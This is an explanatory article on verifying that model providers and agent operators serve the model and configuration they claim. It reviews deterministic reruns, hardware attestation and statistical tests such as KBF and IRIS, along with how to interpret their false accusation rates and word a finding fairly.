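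Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) reduce the checking further in *MarginGate*. Across five models under greedy decoding, batching changed only 0.3–1.3% of tokens, many of them near-ties. They made the output of two models fully deterministic by checking only the near-ties, which were 15–19% of steps.

These methods work on fixed hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs and compared hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. The logits differed by about one part in ten million between an A100 and an H100, so EigenAI's designers plan a separate pool of verifiers for each GPU type.

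Cooper and colleagues have partly removed that limit. Their kernels fix the order of addition based only on the size of the calculation, and avoid the GPU circuits whose rounding differs between generations. With these kernels, the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, produced bit-for-bit identical results on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Other parts of the model, such as attention, still use ordinary software and might give different results.

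When everything is deterministic, the verifier can rerun the model and check that the outputs match exactly. An honest operator with the same configuration can't fail this check because of rounding or chance. But a single extra space in the prompt can cause a mismatch, and the verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the prompt or the model was different. Exact checks are therefore safe only if the operator and verifier agree on every detail, including the date that some prompt templates insert.

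### The case for trusted hardware

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, doubt that software tests can settle whether a model has been replaced with a substitute. They trained classifiers to tell the output of 8-bit models from that of the originals, using 10,000 training samples per version. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried the equality test of Gao and colleagues on 8-bit substitutes. For a smaller model, the test detected the substitute less than 20% of the time, even when all the answers came from it. For a larger model, the detection rate dropped to about 5%, the same as the false accusation rate, when a fifth of the answers came from the substitute.

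Exact comparison failed in the opposite direction, as no provider's answer matched the local copy exactly across 100 greedy queries to each of two models. Token probabilities also varied between GPU types and software versions, starting with the first few tokens. Cai and colleagues originally called these probabilities the strongest software method, though not accurate enough, but the abstract of the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes such methods as "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism" in production.

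That claim is too strong for open-weight models. Cai and colleagues plotted differences over only the first 20 tokens of sample answers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues averaged thousands of tokens and set the threshold using data from honest machines. The Karvonen group's tests detected 4-bit weights despite the noise. The stronger objection is that a production service may also have an unknown template or prompt, and averaging more tokens doesn't help with that.

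Cai and colleagues also warn that the distance measured by Gao and colleagues' test can be quite large even at a reputable provider such as Together.ai. They attribute this to differences in serving software and conclude that the test can't be fully trusted. But they give no figure of their own and cite Gao and colleagues, who found in their audit that all of Together.ai's endpoints passed. The warning is sound in principle, but this example is weak evidence that the test has falsely accused providers.

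#### What the hardware proves

Cai and colleagues propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. Nvidia builds this into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and the operator must combine it with a similar feature in the main processor. When the machine starts, the hardware records hashes of the operating system's core components, and a small startup program checks the rest of the disk. The inference program then checks the hash of the model's weights. The customer receives a signed report of these measurements, called an attestation, over a connection secured by a key that exists only inside the sealed area, so the operator can't send an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

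In their test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100, the protection reduced throughput most when the server handled one request at a time, but it delayed the first token more when the server was busy.

| | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 65 ms → 71 ms | 68 ms → 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 117 → 99 | 971 → 943 |

The 3% loss of throughput under load matters most to providers, who charge by the token and usually serve many customers at once. It was measured with a single small model on one GPU, so it is weak evidence of how much throughput a large model running across many GPUs would lose.

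If the sealed program loads the committed file, attestation can show that the agent used it, which the commitment alone can't do. The prompt can stay secret, and the verifier no longer has to infer the model from its outputs, so an unusual but legitimate prompt can't make the operator appear to be cheating. But a software update also changes the measurements, so the verifier would have to treat an unfamiliar hash as a reason to question the operator rather than as proof of cheating.

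The buyer now has to trust the hardware maker instead of the operator. The evidence depends on how well the manufacturer protects its signing keys and how well the chip resists tampering by the operator, who usually has the machine in its own data centre. The inference program must also be public, and someone has to read it to make sure that it doesn't forward requests elsewhere. For a closed model, the hardware's report can show that the weights behind a name stay the same, but not that they are the weights the developer advertised, unless the developer publishes their hash.

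Cryptographic proofs of the computation would remove the need to trust the chip. But one such system that Karvonen and colleagues reviewed in 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which is too slow for a support agent.

Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed area. An agent that looks up orders in the shop's database or calls another company's search service acts on results from outside that area. An operator who controls one of those services can still change the agent's actions without altering the model, the prompt or the attested program.

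## Checking the test on honest operators and reading a rejection

When an operator offers no attestation, the verifier depends on a statistical test, and it should measure how often that test flags honest operators before it accuses anyone. It can run the complete procedure, from the first prompt to the verdict, on operators it knows to be honest. These controls must not include the operators whose outputs set the threshold, because the threshold was chosen to clear those operators. Suitable controls include the developer's own service, hosts that allow an inspection, and deployments that colleagues set up without seeing the verifier's list of configurations.

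### How many controls are enough

Suppose the test flags a share f of honest operators. The probability that it flags none of n controls is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f for which this probability is still 5% is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. The table gives this 95% upper bound, and the corresponding bound when the test flags one control.

| Honest controls | Upper bound if none is flagged | Upper bound if one is flagged |
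|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
| 26 | 11% | 17% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

The bounds apply only if the controls resemble the operators that the verifier will audit. They also depend on the number of operators tested rather than the number of audits. Auditing one honest operator a hundred times gives a good estimate of how often the test flags that operator, but not of how often it would flag another with an unfamiliar prompt. For example, *API-TAIL* kept its false accusation rate below 10% at all 26 of its honest endpoints, but up to 11% of similar endpoints could still exceed that limit.

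A flag is much weaker evidence of cheating when the false accusation rate is 17% rather than 5%. Suppose one operator in ten cheats and the test catches 88% of them. About a third of the flagged operators are honest if the false accusation rate is 5%, and nearly two thirds are if it is 17%.

### KBF and its sixteen controls

KBF, which Fang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tests resold models with questions about obscure facts. The verifier asks the official service for numbers such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Other models often give different answers to these questions. The verifier then asks the official service again to measure how often its answers differ from the earlier ones, and flags a reseller whose answers differ from them significantly more often.

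For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers kept 681 questions, and the official service changed its answer to 4.3% of them. KBF replaces that figure with a cautious upper limit of about 6.4% and runs a one-sided test at the 5% level. It therefore flags a reseller that disagrees on more than roughly 8% of the questions.

The researchers tested KBF on every pairing of 16 models. In 155 pairings, the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier, and KBF detected all 155 substitutions. It flagged none of the 16 honest controls. In September 2026, they built new question sets for 28 models, 15 of them from the original pool, and KBF again flagged none of the honest retests.

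However, each control again queried the endpoint that had supplied the reference answers, through the same host. This is a fair check for random variation, but close to testing the reference against itself.

Other experiments in the paper more closely resemble auditing a different honest operator. KBF passed all nine compressed versions of two models run by other hosts. It also passed five models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and added documents. A similar experiment on all 16 models produced two false flags in 80 trials, both for a small model that often contradicted itself. KBF also falsely flagged Kimi K2 when an instruction to give approximate answers made the model disagree with its reference on 20% of the questions.

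#### The seven flagged endpoints

Fang and colleagues then audited eleven resale platforms. On six of them, 7 of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with their references. Across all eleven, 12 of 42 endpoints were inconsistent, and ten of those 12 were for the two most expensive Claude models.

The 16 controls alone can't rule out that all seven flags were false. At the upper bound of 17% for the false accusation rate, a survey of 28 honest endpoints would produce seven or more flags 19% of the time. If the 28 later retests count as separate controls, adding them lowers the bound to 6.6% and that probability to about 0.2%, which makes random variation a poor explanation for the seven flags. But all 44 controls were retests of the reference endpoints, so they don't measure how often KBF flags a reseller that serves the right model with its own hidden prompt.

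The size of the disagreement helps in interpreting a rejection. One platform's Claude Opus disagreed with the reference on 47.9% of the questions, far more than any honest variation in the paper. Another platform's disagreed on 19.7%, about as much as the genuine Kimi K2 when instructed to approximate. Two more of the seven were at 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the limit. These results deserve very different levels of suspicion, although they count equally in the headline total.

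Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Substituting another model at the low price would explain this well, but so would reaching the genuine model through a cheaper route that adds different instructions. Fang and colleagues leave the cause open and describe KBF as a screening method.

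### IRIS and the settings it ignores

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which appeared two months after KBF, describes IRIS, a test that prompts an endpoint for random digits or strings. Models' attempts at randomness are biased in characteristic ways, so a classifier can learn which answers are unusual for the claimed model. IRIS counts the unusual answers and estimates what share of requests went to a substitute.

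The researchers chose not to look for changes in temperature, other decoding settings or reasoning effort. They argue that a gateway that bills by the token makes no extra profit from such changes. In one of their checks, IRIS estimated a 4% substitution share after a temperature change and 53% after a real change of model. Excluding these changes is sensible for a verifier that wants to allege substitution, because honest operators often differ in these settings. The profit argument is weaker for an agent sold at a flat monthly price, because its operator saves money by reducing reasoning effort. A buyer whose contract promises a certain effort needs a different test to check it.

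IRIS also shows why a low average false accusation rate isn't enough. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, it detected the substitute 85% of the time on average across the 218 of 272 pairings that looked distinguishable beforehand. The false accusation rate averaged 1.7% but reached 55.7% for the worst pairing. The high rates came from 22 pairings in which a short sample of honest answers happened to contain nothing unusual, so a few unusual answers later looked like strong evidence of substitution. Allowing for the uncertainty in that sample reduced the worst false accusation rate to 39%, but it also reduced the average detection rate to 78%. A verifier should therefore publish the worst result among its controls as well as the average.

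Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare different hosts of the same open-weight model, and it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compression and numerical software. If they are right, an IRIS flag can mean that the host runs the named model differently, even though the method ignores temperature.

Fang and colleagues tested IRIS and several older methods alongside KBF. LLMmap compares an endpoint's answers with a library of known models and picks the closest. The last two columns of the table cover five models under the six combinations of role prompt, temperature and added documents.

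| Method | Honest retests flagged | Honest endpoints flagged under varied settings | Substitutions caught under varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model equality testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

The comparison favours KBF, because the KBF team ran the competing methods itself and had chosen its own questions for answers that stay stable when settings vary. Even allowing for this, it is striking that model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, caught every substitution but also flagged nearly every honest endpoint whose settings differed from the reference.

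### How one study supported its accusations

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the models come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and audited eight models at each of three services. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

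Besides LLMmap, they used model equality testing, which rejected a match with the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons. They also measured accuracy on maths, science, medical and legal questions, and checked whether response times and token counts varied more than at the official service. To check the tests themselves, they built three honest endpoints and three with a known substitute, and made 100 decisions about each. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of decisions, and model equality testing did so in 4.67%.

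These checks make it much harder to attribute the flags to random variation. They don't rule out an unlisted configuration, because one hidden prompt could affect the fingerprint, the distribution of answers, the accuracy and the token counts all at once. The test bed also had only three honest endpoints, so it gives little information about how honest operators vary, however many decisions the researchers made.

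The accuracy results are useful partly because they conflict with some of the fingerprints. LLMmap matched "GPT-5" at two services to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, but those endpoints scored 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition maths problems. The researchers note that they would expect a much larger gap from such a weak substitute. The simplest explanation is that LLMmap identified the wrong model, though the service may still have replaced GPT-5 with something else. Two other matches make little commercial sense, since they imply that the service supplied GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o to customers who paid for GPT-4o-mini.

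The opposite happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap identified it correctly at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 84% at the official service. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, buyers would have good reason to complain, but not that the model was fake.

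Zhang, Jiang and colleagues explain that a fingerprint match doesn't prove which model answered and that their term "deceptive model claim" doesn't establish intent. The caution is right, but most readers will take "deceptive" to mean that somebody lied. The researchers didn't contact the services because doing so might have changed how the endpoints behaved. That was a good reason not to ask during data collection, but asking for the configuration afterward could have ruled out some innocent explanations.

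### Deviations without deceit

A rejection means the outputs don't fit the honest configurations the verifier tested, unless the log was unusual by chance. The operator may have substituted the model, used an unlisted prompt, or had a bug, or the verifier's reference may be wrong.

Bugs can look much like partial substitution. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third could remove the most likely token from consideration, depending on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running.

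An auditor looking for a small share of very odd replies could easily have flagged this service. Repeating the audit might have made the case look stronger, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a customer reached the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem for weeks. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand. No outsider has checked its account, but the technical detail makes it credible.

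Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 vendors illustrates the problem of unlisted settings. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sent each vendor 4,000 requests involving tools and compared the responses with those of its official service. It advised vendors that did badly to update their software and correct the format of the labels that identify earlier tool calls. Kimi's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores people reported to misused decoding parameters. Moonshot's newer test therefore checks the parameters first and measures performance only if they are right.

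Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, and Kimi's 2025 announcement promoted the official service's better tool calling, so the company had a commercial interest in the comparison. But it treated bad results mainly as engineering faults to fix. The engineer in the vLLM post had to debug his own deployment and was not hiding a substitute model.

The reference can also go out of date. Fang and colleagues retested 11 of their endpoints after almost six months. Ten still matched their stored answers, but the official GLM-5 service now gave answers that differed from its stored ones on 16.5% of the questions, up from 4.2%. A verifier using the old answers would probably have flagged an honest reseller of the current GLM-5.

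### From a rejection to a cause

A verifier that has just obtained a rejection can work through the following steps.

1. Report an inconsistency to the operator, without naming a cause. Before doing so, save the log, the test code and the reference, so that nobody can adjust them later.
2. Check the reference. Run it again on the same day as the audit, compare the exact tokens that reach the model, and use a second trusted copy if there is one.
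3. Ask for the configuration, including the system prompt, decoding settings, software version and any faults during the period. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret can disclose it to an arbiter.
4. Decide whether the claim allows that configuration. If it does, add it to the list, and test both the old log and a fresh one.
5. Name a cause only when there is direct evidence for it. For substitution, this could be a fresh log that fits a particular substitute well and fits no configuration the operator has disclosed, or records that show where the requests went.

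The fourth step gives honest operators the most protection. In the earlier example, an operator's extra sentence raises handovers from 10% to 12%, and the first test, with 1,000 decisions, flags it 67% of the time. If the verifier repeats the same test on another 1,000 decisions, both tests flag the operator 45% of the time. If the verifier adds the disclosed prompt before the second test, the chance that both flag it falls to about 3%. A substitute with a 15% handover rate would still fail the second test 88% of the time.

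If an operator doesn't answer or refuses to disclose anything, the verifier can publish the inconsistency and the refusal, and the buyer can reasonably switch to another operator. The operator's silence still isn't evidence that it ran a particular substitute for the claimed policy.

#### Could the operator invent a configuration?

A dishonest operator could pass the retest by inventing an excuse. If its substitute model handed over 15% of cases, the operator could write a prompt that makes the claimed model do the same and say the prompt had been there all along. It could then start running the genuine model with that prompt, so the fresh log would fit perfectly. Passing the retest would therefore show that the operator is honest now without showing that it was honest before.

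This is why the verifier should test the old log too, and on more than the outcome that raised suspicion. A prompt that produces the right number of handovers may still produce the wrong number of refunds, the wrong order of tool calls or the wrong replies to obscure questions. The verifier shouldn't say in advance which of these it will measure. It should also accept only one configuration for each period.

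A determined operator might still invent a configuration that explains the log, especially if the log is short. Requiring operators to commit to a configuration before any dispute gives much better protection. Without that commitment, the verifier can report that the disclosed configuration explains the log but that nobody can confirm when the operator adopted it. Some cheats will escape this way. Refusing all later explanations would catch them, but it would also reject every honest operator whose prompt the verifier had failed to guess.

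### Wording the finding

The shop with the disputed log could write this:

> The agent escalated ten of 100 complaints about late parcels, more than we would expect from Qwen3.8-27B at temperature 0.7 with our test prompt (p = 1.3%). We don't know the operator's prompt or temperature and have asked for both.

It should not write this:

> We are 98.7% certain that the operator has secretly replaced Qwen3.8-27B with a cheaper model.

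The second version treats the p-value as the probability that the operator is honest. It also names a cause the shop hasn't tested and an intention that escalation counts can't reveal. In the first version, a reader can see which configuration the shop tested and what could change the conclusion. For instance, the same log is unremarkable at T = 1.0.

### From single answers to agents

The procedure applies equally well to an agent that works through many steps, but the measured error rates may not hold for such an agent. In the experiments above, the researchers mostly sent separate prompts to an endpoint, whereas an agent's decisions within a conversation depend on one another.

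Suppose a log has 1,000 decisions from 50 conversations of 20 decisions each, and any two decisions in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the handover rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as for independent decisions, so the log contains about as much information as 208 independent decisions. A verifier who ignores the correlation and tests at the 5% level will flag an operator that matches the reference exactly about 23% of the time. The verifier should treat each conversation as one observation, or each customer if the agent remembers earlier conversations. Sticky routing is another reason to group decisions this way.

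Some tests of tool use come closer to real agents. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, adapted from Moonshot's test, gives each vendor multi-turn conversations with a set of tools and checks whether the next response matches the official one. Because the conversation history is fixed, the test can't show how an early choice by the agent would change later tool results and the rest of the conversation. Kimi warns that tool errors compound in agents, and its newer suite includes a complete coding task, but the company hasn't released that part because it depends on a special test environment.

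Fang and colleagues also ran KBF through three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. KBF flagged none of the four combinations of agent and model, even though one agent added about 30 kilobytes of instructions. This is encouraging for a verifier who wants to know which model an agent uses. However, zero flags in four controls is compatible with a false accusation rate of up to 53%. The agents also only answered factual questions, so a match doesn't show whether an agent's refunds and escalations follow the claimed policy.

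KBF, IRIS and the shadow-API study provide no false accusation rate for honest agents that act over many steps with their own memories and tools. To measure one, researchers could ask many people to each build a customer support agent on the same model, with its own prompt, memory and order database. They could then give every agent the same simulated customers and audit whole conversations. If the test flagged none of 59 agents, the verifier could put the false accusation rate below 5%, at least for support agents of that kind.
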